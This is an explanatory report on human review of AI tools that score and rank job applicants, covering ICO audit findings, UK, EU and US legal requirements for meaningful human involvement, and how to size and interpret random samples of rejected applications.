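# Human review of AI scoring and ranking in recruitment: random samples, risk triggers and reviewer training

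## What recruitment tools produce and what a human check can establish

Many employers use software to score, grade or rank job applicants, and ask staff to check the results. In this check, called human review, a reviewer reads an application against the requirements of the job and decides whether the software's score, grade or rank is right. The provider is the company that builds or supplies the tool, and the employer is the organisation that uses it to fill vacancies.

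*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of employers in the US, the UK and Germany in which 94% of respondents used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. Employers mostly use these tools early in the process, before an applicant deals with a person. *Key findings*, published in March 2026 by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports that employers use them mainly for roles that attract very many applicants and for graduate or early-career roles where CVs give little to go on. The ICO drew on evidence from over 30 employers, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). Human involvement is often missing when applicants are rejected. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

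### From application to score

A recruitment tool turns an application into data, such as the words of a CV, the text of an answer or the moves in a game. It then applies a formula or a trained model to the data to produce a number, a grade or a place in a list. CV matching compares the skills and experience in a CV with the job description and gives a match score, such as 7 out of 10 or 60%. Tools for written answers grade each element of an application form or each reply to an interview question. Game-based tests record how an applicant plays a set of short online games and use this to estimate whether the applicant suits the role. Language-model scoring gives the application and the job requirements to a general text model, like the one behind ChatGPT, and takes a score from its reply.

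The games of one provider, pymetrics, are unusually well documented because *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions. Applicants played 12 or 16 games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 players who already worked in the role from random players in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 became "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend".

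These scores measure different things. The pymetrics score roughly measures how closely a candidate resembles the employer's existing staff. Li and colleagues built a CV-screening model that predicted whether an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. One provider in the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), a report on audits of such companies, predicted whether a recruiter would move the candidate to the next stage. None of these is the same as meeting the written criteria for the job, though an employer presumably hopes that candidates who score well also meet them. When a reviewer applying the criteria disagrees with the tool, the tool may have made an error in what it was built to measure, or it may have been measuring something other than the criteria.

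### The cut-off

A score leads to rejections only once someone sets a cut-off. The cut-off can be a fixed score, in which case the number of people who advance depends on who applied. It can also be a place in the ranking, such as the top thousand, in which case whether an application advances depends on how strong the others are. At pymetrics, an average of 41.8% of applications fell below the fixed cut-off of 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues treat falling below it as equivalent to rejection, since a position drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to feasibly read. Some clients preferred three colours or five tiers to a plain yes or no, which just adds more cut-offs to the same score.

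A small difference in score near a cut-off can decide whether a candidate is rejected. For *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International submitted one CV to ten identical Legal Officer vacancies on Talenteria, a platform that uses OpenAI's models in candidate screening. The scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The group then repeated the exercise with a cut-off of 6. Two of the identical candidates scored below 6, but the platform left them uncategorised instead of filing them under "Reject". It also left a third uncategorised, who had scored 7. For a Technologist vacancy, it rejected two candidates who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Both the score and the step that applies the cut-off can therefore be wrong, and a reviewer who looks only at scores will miss errors in the second.

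These were small tests in a free trial version. Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since updated its models and scoring logic, that recruiters can now override the match score, and that it does not intend the tool to be the sole basis for rejecting anyone. The variation still affects how a check is set up. A pymetrics model gives the same score whenever it receives the same game data, so an auditor can reproduce an old result. With a tool that behaves as Talenteria's did in the trial, running the application again may produce a different score, so the reviewer needs a stored copy of the output used in the original decision.

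### Two errors, in a campaign of 10,000

In a hypothetical campaign, an employer receives 10,000 applications. Its tool advances 1,000 to the next stage and rejects 9,000, and staff have time to review 400 of the rejected files. The number of applications is realistic, since the ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. The 10% pass rate is much lower than at pymetrics, whose models recommended 58.2% of applicants for the average position.

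The tool can make two kinds of error. Judged by the written job criteria, a wrongful rejection is a rejected applicant who should have advanced, and a wrongful advancement is an advanced applicant who should have been rejected. Recruiters and interviewers tend to notice wrongful advancements when they meet the applicants. They don't meet the applicants who were wrongly rejected, so the 400 reviews are used on the 9,000.

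A tool can have a low error rate among its rejections and still reject a large share of the applicants who meet the criteria. Suppose that 5% of the 9,000 rejections are wrongful, which is 450 people, and that 800 of the 1,000 applicants who advanced met the criteria. The pool then held 1,250 applicants who met the criteria, and the tool rejected 36% of them, even though 95% of its rejections were correct. An employer can estimate the 5% by reviewing rejected files, but to estimate the 36% it also needs to know how many of the 1,000 advanced correctly.

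Both errors are defined relative to the criteria, which have to be specific. Privacy International also tried Talenteria's "knockout questions", short questions that disqualify applicants who answer badly. It asked which coding languages the candidate knew and entered Java, C++, C#, Python and Javascript as the expected answer. A candidate who listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL got one star out of four and the verdict "No match", because Java and C# were missing. Privacy International thought this plainly unreasonable, since skill in one language carries over to others. But if the job required Java and C#, the tool was right, so a reviewer without a written criterion could defend either verdict. Talenteria replied that knockout questions are for strict requirements such as a licence or permission to work.

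### Three activities under one name

People use "human review" for three different jobs, and an employer that does one of them can easily believe that it has done another.

Quality review is a human check of a selection of the tool's outputs to find out whether the tool works properly. It shows how often the tool makes mistakes, on what sort of file, and whether someone should move the cut-off or switch the tool off. Both providers and employers can do it. The provider can change the model and compare results across customers, while the employer knows what its own criteria mean. The 400 reviews in the invented campaign are quality review by the employer.

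In per-candidate review, a person considers each applicant before the decision on that applicant takes effect. This is the employer's responsibility because the decision is the employer's. The ICO gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates on their interview answers. A recruiter goes through all the scores and profiles, including the answers, can also look at CVs, and then decides whether to progress or reject each person. Quality review does not amount to per-candidate review, however well the reviewers do it. After 400 reviews, the campaign still has 8,600 rejected applicants whose files no person has opened. The difference between the two kinds of review has consequences under UK law.

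The time needed to review every candidate depends on how much reading counts as consideration. Li and colleagues cite a study of software-engineering recruitment in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a CV. At that pace, the 9,000 rejected files would take about 78 hours, enough time to spend nearly 12 minutes on each of 400 files. Reading every file for 31 seconds seems unlikely to catch much, and spending 12 minutes on each of 400 does not directly help the other 8,600 candidates, so an employer has to know which of these two problems it is trying to solve.

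The remaining activity is review at the applicant's request, in which someone who has been turned down asks for a person to look again and the employer reopens that one case. According to the law firm Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the ICO expects employers to explain the right to challenge a decision and to request human review. The ICO also found that many employers already had standard procedures for contesting recruitment decisions. Requested reviews can correct individual mistakes, but they are poor evidence about the tool because the people who ask select themselves, and an applicant who cannot see the score or the reasons for it has little to base a complaint on. A low number of complaints may therefore mean that the tool made few errors or that applicants could not detect them.

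### What the ICO found when it audited providers

The fullest official account of how quality review works in practice comes from the ICO's audits of providers that agreed to take part, which ran from August 2023 to May 2024. Auditors read policies and design documents, interviewed technical and compliance staff, and made 296 recommendations. The providers accepted 97% of these in full and the rest in part. The ICO (2024) announced on 6 November 2024 that it had confirmed the companies had carried out the recommended actions, but in its report it said only that the companies it followed up had done work towards them. The audits did not cover generative AI, so they offer no direct evidence on language-model scoring.

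Most providers had a person involved somewhere, for instance to review a sample of outputs. The ICO suggested that they carry out both random and risk-based reviews, and listed three kinds of trigger for the risk-based ones:

- uncertain or ambiguous inputs
- unexpected or ungraded outputs
- performance metrics that highlight potential bias

Checking files drawn at random shows how often the tool goes wrong overall, while risk triggers direct reviewers to cases where it is more likely to have gone wrong. The ICO suggested considering a combination of the two but did not make this a formal recommendation, and its chapter on human review gives no number of files to check and no rule for dividing effort between the methods. It formally recommended that providers run sampling checks whenever they change an algorithm, keep records of reviews and of what they did as a result, and write down when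 a person may override the tool and how managers will check the reviewers.

The auditors found that where review was a formal stage of the process, staff had training in what to check, how to identify and record a problem, and what to do about it. Where it was informal, staff typically had no training, and they did not review consistently or thoroughly. These observations come from interviews and documents, and the ICO published no measure of how often reviewers disagreed. Training and formal procedure also occurred together, so the audits cannot separate their effects.

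One provider had hardly any review of its search tool, which suggested candidates from a large database. It relied on recruiters at its client employers to report suggestions that did not fit the vacancy, but it had not made this clear to them or given them a way to report anything. It also could not show the auditors that anyone checked the outputs by other means. The ICO told it to introduce proper reviews and a feedback channel. The channel alone would have exposed only bad suggestions, because recruiters have no way of noticing good candidates the tool never showed them.

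Some providers that gave employers an indicative grade for each element of a written application had a better arrangement. They reviewed a random sample of grades, separately reviewed those that recruiters had changed, and tracked the number of changes.

### Why reviewers test against criteria and not performance

Employers care about how well people do the job, but they cannot check a tool against that for rejected applicants, because the information does not exist. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes the general difficulty, using bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge released the defendant. Earlier decisions therefore determine which outcomes are observed, and the cases with outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour,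 2025) describes this as the problem of evaluating a new system on data that the old system generated. In the invented campaign, the employer will eventually have performance records for the people it hires from among the 1,000, and none for the 9,000.

Researchers can partly work around missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some human decision-makers are more lenient than others. Li and colleagues, who saw hiring outcomes only for interviewed candidates, similarly used differences in leniency between CV screeners to whom the firm had randomly assigned applicants. They also inferred the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar CVs. Both approaches need similar people who received different decisions. A single tool with a single cut-off does not provide them, because it rejects everyone below the cut-off and there is no more lenient version that let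 some of them through.

That leaves the written criteria as a more limited standard. A reviewer can establish that a rejected applicant had the required qualification and experience and that the tool should have advanced the file. But reviewers may not be able to tell whether the applicant would have been good at the job. Among the interviewed candidates in Li and colleagues' data, those whom human screeners had been most inclined to select were no more likely to be hired, and if anything slightly less likely, while high scores from the study's models were associated with being hired. A reviewer's overall impression of a candidate is therefore weak evidence that a tool made a mistake, which strengthens the case for holding reviewers to specific written requirements.

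An employer that wants to know how its rejected applicants would have performed has to interview some of them and hire some. Li and colleagues argue for a version of this in which the screening model deliberately selects some candidates for whom its predictions are uncertain, to learn from the results. This requires interview places as well as reading time, and 400 desk reviews cannot replace it.

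## What the law asks of human review

Under UK law, a rejection made with no meaningful human involvement is a solely automated decision, even if people review a sample of other rejections. In the hypothetical campaign, the 8,600 rejected applicants outside the sample are in the same legal position as if nobody had reviewed any rejections.

UK law allows an employer to reject applicants without a person considering them, provided the employer gives them certain protections. So before an employer decides how many files to sample, it needs to decide whether a person will consider every applicant.

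### The line in UK law

The rules are in articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced them to replace the old article 22, which banned solely automated decisions with significant effects except in a few circumstances. The new articles permit most such decisions if the employer applies safeguards. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

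Article 22A covers a decision about a person that has a legal or similarly significant effect and in which there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives recruitment without such involvement as an example of a significant effect. For involvement to be meaningful, the draft expects the reviewer to:

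- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome
- have the ability, discretion and authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should do this for every decision about a person. The draft rejects ad hoc spot checks because they leave some decisions unchecked. Drawing files at random and documenting the method doesn't solve this problem, because even a well-drawn sample leaves most decisions unchecked.

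The reviewer must also act before the employer applies the decision, while the outcome can still change. If the employer in the invented campaign reviews its 400 files before sending any rejections, and the reviewers can reverse the result, those 400 decisions may well have meaningful involvement. If it sends all 9,000 rejections on Monday and starts reviewing on Tuesday, none of the 9,000 decisions has meaningful involvement. Reviewers can still reverse a mistaken rejection, but the original decision was solely automated. Designing or configuring the tool doesn't count as involvement either, because it happens before anyone applies.

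Some automated filtering falls outside these rules. The draft distinguishes a system that evaluates personal information from one that just applies a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. On that reasoning, when a screening question removes applicants without a legally required driving licence, the software is probably just carrying out the employer's own decision. A match score with a cut-off is different because, although a person chose the cut-off, the tool evaluated the applicant to produce the score.

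### The red, amber and green case

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, examines what employers do in practice. More than 30 employers talked to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them thought their tools supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions.

Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. They could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. These findings are good evidence that the problem exists, but they come from voluntary conversations rather than an audit, and the ICO does not say how many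 of the employers had the problem, so they are a poor guide to how common it is.

In the report's case study, a tool labels each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see both the colour and the candidate's answers to the tool's questions. The manager has been trained to review all of the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions.

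This process fails because nothing the manager does with a red file is likely to change the result, although the manager has access to the answers, has had training and makes the final click. The training also looks inadequate, because a manager could follow it exactly and review every score without ever reading an answer.

This conclusion applies only to the candidates rated red. The ICO points out that the same process can include meaningful human involvement for one applicant and none for another. An employer therefore cannot describe its whole process as human-led just because managers study the people they advance.

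The ICO contrasts this manager with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's scores and interview answers before deciding on each person, and it accepts the recruiter's review as meaningful involvement. It does not say how long the recruiter should spend on a file or how often an attentive recruiter would disagree with the tool.

An employer therefore has to find its own evidence that the human involvement is real. The most obvious evidence is what happens to low-scoring files. If 5% of the 9,000 rejections in the invented campaign are wrongful, a manager who properly considered all of them should find about 450 people to advance. A log showing that the manager opened every file and advanced nobody would suggest rubber-stamping, unless the employer had good reason to think the tool made almost no mistakes.

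Employers' accounts of their own oversight are weaker evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. It also reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and infers that many systems retain some human involvement. The recruitment findings give reason to doubt this inference, because most of those employers also believed their tools only supported human decisions.

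### The employer's two options

An employer can ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate, or it can make solely automated decisions and apply the safeguards in article 22C. The employer makes this choice even when it buys the tool from a vendor. Buying a system does not transfer responsibility to the vendor, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings.

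The first option takes a lot of staff time when there are many applications. The ICO expects human involvement for all candidates within a hiring stage, so a person would have to consider all 10,000 applications in the invented campaign, including the 1,000 the tool would advance. At five minutes each, that is about 833 hours, or 22 weeks of full-time work for one person. The 400 reviews would take about 78 hours.

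Under this option, sampling checks the reviewers as well as the tool. A senior recruiter can draw completed decisions at random and reread the files to see whether the first reviewer considered them properly. Risk triggers can flag managers who reject 200 people in an hour or always follow the tool's recommendation. Recruiters can also use triggers to select files for a second review, but cannot use them to choose which candidates get a first review.

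Suppose an employer sends every application near the cut-off to a recruiter and lets the tool reject those well below it. This is a sensible use of reviewing time, and the borderline candidates may get meaningful human involvement, but the candidates the tool rejects get none. Legally, this is a version of the red, amber and green process, and the employer owes the automatically rejected applicants the safeguards.

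Under the second option, the employer must have measures that:

- give people information about the decisions taken about them
- let them put their point of view
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest the decision

The first of these may be the hardest. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of the draft, calls for an explanation of the decision about the specific person, including the factors behind it, rather than a general account of how the system works. An employer that rejects 9,000 applicants would need 9,000 such explanations, all of them true, and would presumably generate them by software. If the provider cannot explain why an applicant scored 4 rather than 7, the employer will struggle to use this option lawfully.

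Human intervention is a review that the applicant can request and that has a real possibility of changing the result. Spot checks do not satisfy this safeguard either, because the applicant cannot start them. The reviewer should have all the data the system used and consider anything the applicant adds.

The employer has to respond to such requests within a month, or within three if the request is complex or the person has made several. It therefore needs reviewing time that it has not committed to the sample. If 2% of the 9,000 rejected applicants ask, it will have 180 reviews to do, and if 10% ask, it will have 900, more than twice the campaign's whole capacity. Nobody can know the rate in advance, and giving applicants better information could raise or lower it. The ICO argues that clear explanations avoid unnecessary challenges, but an applicant who learns the reason for a rejection may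 also find something to dispute.

Quality review fits better under this option because it is meant to find faults that applicants cannot see. The ICO wants employers to analyse the results of requested reviews, since frequent reversals may point to a problem with the system. A random sample also covers applicants who never request a review. Bias testing belongs here too. According to Dechert, the ICO expects employers using automated decision-making in recruitment to test regularly, with monthly bias reviews.

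The second option is also limited when a solely automated decision relies even partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The employer then needs the person's explicit consent or has to meet one of two narrow conditions involving substantial public interest. This limit may affect some recruitment tools, so an employer using games or recorded interviews should find out what the tool infers from them before relying on this option.

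Which option treats applicants better is debatable. Per-candidate review gives a human the chance to notice each applicant, but a rushed reviewer may just accept the tool's result 9,000 times. Automated rejection might correct more mistakes if it comes with good explanations, prompt reviews for applicants who request them and a serious sampling programme. The ICO's position doesn't rule that out. But an employer cannot give the dashboard a quick glance and also omit safeguards for the people it rejects. It can use different options at different stages, for instance by automating the first sift with safeguards and having recruiters consider everyone who reaches the second.

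### Where the guidance and the statutory code stand

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is still a draft. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the Mondaq article reported that the final version would follow in the summer, but it was not published then. The ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, now gives winter 2026 as the date and puts the project at the drafting stage. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming.

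There is no final official text on sampling, reviewer competence or training. The draft chapters make clear that spot checks do not replace involvement or intervention, and that reviewers should be trained to understand the system's capabilities, limitations and risks, including bias and discrimination. They do not set a minimum number of training hours, a test for reviewers, an acceptable error rate or a sample size. An employer that wants two reviewers to reach the same verdict on the same file has to develop its own method.

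The ICO could still change the draft, but it seems unlikely to reverse its position on spot checks. Its reasoning closely follows the wording of article 22A, and it takes a similar position in its advertising report. Meaningful oversight there requires more than reviewing campaign results after the event, according to Hunton's summary, *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*.

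Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which Mondaq says is unlikely to start before 2027. The regulations impose nothing new on employers. The final code will carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases and the ICO will have to consider it in enforcement. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the front page of the draft guidance, confirms that the guidance will inform the code. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) says that a call for evidence on AI agents, which closed on 20 November, will also inform it.

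Articles 22A to 22D already apply to employers, despite the delay. The maximum fine under the UK GDPR is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The European Union

The EU kept the rule that the UK relaxed. Article 22 of the EU GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A recruitment process that is lawful in London may therefore be unlawful in Paris.

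A nominal human decision has also become a harder way to avoid the rules on automated decisions. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned loans, but a recruiter who routinely follows a provider's score is in a similar position.

Enforcement of article 22 is moving closer to recruitment. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links the article to a fine of €825 million against Uber. *Automated Recruitment*, a December 2026 article by the compliance vendor Privacy Track, reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has chosen automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. The vendor expects regulators to test whether human review is real, whatever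 an employer calls its tool.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Reviewers can be aware of this bias and still fail to resist it, and experiments are a better guide than the Act to how well they resist it.

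Article 26 covers the organisation using the system, which in recruitment is usually the employer. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, tell the provider and suspend use. Random samples and risk triggers are obvious ways to monitor it. Neither article sets a sample size or requires a person to check every output, so an employer could satisfy article 26 and still breach article 22 of the GDPR.

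These AI Act duties were due to apply to recruitment from 2 August 2026. An amendment that year moved the date to 2 December 2027. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of article 22, and state and city rules mostly concern testing, notice and appeals. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. It does not measure whether the tool rejected people who met the job criteria, so it can miss a tool that is wrong equally often about every group. The law does not require human review. It covers tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, so an employer has some room to argue that the law does not apply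 because its tool is only one factor among several.

California has two sets of rules. One set, the employment regulations in force since 1 October 2025, applies the state's discrimination law to automated systems. These regulations make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when someone brings a claim, and require employers to keep the related records for four years. A court is therefore likely to consider what an employer found when sampling its tool's decisions and how it responded.

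The state's privacy regulations come closer to the UK approach. Businesses within their scope that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. When the rules apply, applicants generally have a right to opt out. One exception is for businesses that let applicants appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Another is for hiring tools used solely to assess ability to do the job, provided that the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Quality review could supply evidence that a tool meets those conditions.

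Colorado's law is the least settled. The 2024 act provided for annual impact assessments and for an appeal after an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators later moved its start from February to 30 June 2026, and negotiations over replacing it continued that year. Many published summaries describe the 2024 text, so employers recruiting there should work from the current statute.

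## Random sampling: how many files to check and what the result shows

The laws described above do not set a sample size, so an employer has to work one out from what it wants to know. In a random sample, files are drawn by chance and the employer knows each file's probability of selection, which lets it draw conclusions about the files nobody read. In the invented campaign, 400 random files are enough to estimate the wrongful rejection rate to within about two percentage points, but not to reliably find a fault that affects only a handful of applicants.

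### Drawing the sample

The employer starts with a complete list of the tool's outputs, called a sampling frame. If a file is missing from the list, it cannot be sampled, so reviewers cannot find errors in it. The list should therefore include applicants removed by knockout questions, files the tool left ungraded, and applicants who withdrew after the tool had scored them. It should record the score, outcome, vacancy and tool version for each file.

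A simple way to check for missing applications is to compare the list with the number received. If 10,000 people applied and the list has 9,940 rows, 60 applications are unaccounted for, perhaps because the software could not open them. Applicants who withdrew need their own label. The tool may have scored them wrongly, but nobody rejected them, so they don't belong in the wrongful rejection rate.

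The list from which files are sampled needs to include rejected applicants as well as those shortlisted. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that an employer may reject a low-scoring application before a recruiter can review it. A manager who checks only the 1,000 advanced candidates cannot find wrongful rejections, so finding no errors among them doesn't show how many applicants were wrongly rejected.

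Next, the employer divides the list into strata, which are parts of the applicant pool that it samples separately, such as score bands or vacancies. Without strata, a random draw may include very few files from a vacancy with few applicants. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941), a guide to checking the Bell telephone system's equipment, recommends drawing at random from each part in proportion to its size when quality may differ between parts. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,000 rejected applicants scored just below the cut-off, 3,000 in a middle band and 5,000 lower still. A proportionate sample of 400 would contain about 45, 133 and 222 files from these bands. If the employer samples one band more heavily, it has to weight the results before combining them.

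A computer should draw the files within each stratum. The employer should keep the list and the random seed, the starting number that lets an auditor repeat the draw. Reviewers must not replace a long or awkward file with an easier one, because the difficult files may be the ones the tool gets wrong.

When applications arrive over several months, the employer has no complete list to sample from at the start. EDRM's *Application of Sampling to E-Discovery Search Result Evaluation*, guidance for lawyers who search electronic documents, suggests skipping a random number of items after each one selected. Alternatively, the employer can give each rejected file a 4.4% chance of selection as it comes in. With 9,000 rejections, this produces about 400 reviews, though the total could easily be 370 or 430.

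Reviewers should finish before the employer sends the rejections, so that the employer can correct any mistakes first and hold back the whole batch if the sample contains too many. At nearly 12 minutes each, the 400 reviews take about 78 hours, or roughly a week for two people. Applicants wait a little longer, which seems reasonable.

### Twelve errors in 400 files

If the reviewers find 12 wrongful rejections in the 400 files, the sample rate is 3%, which suggests about 270 among the 9,000. Another random sample would probably have produced a different number, so the employer also needs a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples.

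The Wilson interval suits this problem. To construct it, a statistician considers every possible true rate and keeps those that could plausibly have produced the observed result. The limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the proportion of errors in the sample (0.03), n is the number of files (400), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is (0.0348 ± 0.0174) ÷ 1.0096, or 1.7% to 5.2%. Of the 9,000 rejections, that is roughly 155 to 465 people.

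Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives 1.3% to 4.7%. Its upper limit corresponds to about 45 fewer people than Wilson's. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the textbook formula is unreliable, especially for the low error rates common in quality control. When the true rate is 0.5%, a supposed 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with a sample of 591, but only 79.2% with a sample of 592. If the sample contains no errors, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the tool is certain to be free of errors.

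For samples of more than 40, Brown and colleagues found that the Wilson interval and two alternatives were very similar, and recommended the simplest, the Agresti–Coull interval. For a 95% interval, this amounts to adding two errors and two correct files to the count and then using the textbook formula. Twelve errors in 400 files become 14 in 404, which again gives 1.7% to 5.2%. An employer without a statistician can do this in a spreadsheet.

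The following Wilson intervals all assume that 3% of the sampled rejections were wrongful:

| Files reviewed | Wrongful rejections found | 95% interval | Equivalent among 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 92 to 761 |
| 400 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% | 155 to 465 |
| 1,600 | 48 | 2.3% to 4.0% | 204 to 356 |

Quadrupling the number of reviews roughly halves the width of the interval. An employer that wants to detect a change from 3% to 4% would need at least 1,600 reviews, but one that only needs to know whether its tool rejects hundreds of suitable people has little reason to pay for that many.

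The number of files reviewed matters much more than the percentage. A random sample of 400 from 90,000 rejections would give almost the same interval as 400 from 9,000. A rule such as "check 5% of rejections" therefore works badly. It requires 4,500 reviews in the larger pool, but only 10 for a vacancy with 200 rejections, which is too few to learn much from.

The same limit applies to strata. If six of the 12 errors came from the 45 files just below the cut-off, the observed error rate in that band would be 13%, but the interval would run from about 6% to 26%. The employer would have good reason to look more closely at the band but wouldn't know its true error rate. Dividing 400 reviews among 20 vacancies leaves 20 files for each. Even if reviewers found no errors in one vacancy's 20 files, the true error rate for that vacancy could be as high as 14%.

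An estimate also leaves most of the affected people unidentified. The employer can put the 12 applicants back into the process, but it has reason to think that between 143 and 453 others are in the same position.

### When the sample finds nothing

If the reviewers find no errors, the employer can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report operations without complications. When an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/n. For 400 files the limit is 0.75%, or about 68 of the 9,000 rejected applicants.

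The rule follows from the probability of finding no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance that 400 random files contain no error is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is approximately 3/400. The Wilson formula gives a higher limit of 0.95%, mainly because it allows for error at both ends of the interval. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) restate the rule by saying that after no events in one group of patients, three events in another group of the same size would be quite possible. An employer that finds no errors in one sample and three in the next therefore has little evidence that its tool has become worse.

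A low overall error rate can also hide a fault that harms everyone in a small group. Suppose the tool misreads one foreign qualification and wrongly rejects all 20 applicants who hold it. The chance that a random sample of 400 from the 9,000 contains none of the 20 is about (8,600/9,000)²⁰, or 40%. There is another 37% chance that it contains exactly one, which a reviewer could easily record as an isolated mistake. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the employer would need to review about 1,250 files.

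Checking a larger sample is a slow way to solve this. Someone who already suspected a problem with the qualification could search for it and read all 20 files in an afternoon. Random sampling is useful for finding faults that nobody has thought of, provided they affect enough people to appear in the sample.

### The elusion test in legal document review

US lawyers have a similar problem when they have to give the other side the relevant documents in a lawsuit. They use search terms or software to select documents from a collection that may contain hundreds of thousands, and nobody reads most of the rest. To estimate what the search missed, they use an elusion test. The article *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes this as a random sample of the documents that the lawyers do not plan to hand over or have a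 person review. The proportion of relevant documents in the sample gives an estimate for all the documents in that group. In the same way, a random sample of the tool's 9,000 rejections gives an estimate of how many suitable applicants it rejected.

A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows that a low error rate in a sample can still mean many missed documents overall. According to Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, a 2023 ruling by a court-appointed official, Deal Genius reviewed 2,397 randomly selected documents from its discard pile and found two that were relevant, a rate of 0.08%. The pile later grew to 662,502 documents. At that rate, about 530 of them would be relevant, but the Wilson interval runs from about 150 to 2,000.

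O2COOL then asked for one more search of the pile, which returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search. But the sample covered only about 0.4% of the pile, so it had roughly an 89% chance of missing all 28 even if Deal Genius had drawn it perfectly. The miss is therefore poor evidence of a badly drawn sample, though it confirms that a targeted search can find a cluster of errors that a random sample is likely to miss.

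According to the ruling, Deal Genius had also included in the pile potentially hundreds of thousands of emails outside the scope of the case. These emails were unlikely to be relevant, so they lowered the error rate without improving the search. Similarly, if half of the 9,000 rejections are duplicates, blank forms or people without a required licence, the wrongful rejection rate will look low even if the tool wrongly rejects many of the serious applicants. The employer should put such files in a separate stratum and report the rate for the rest.

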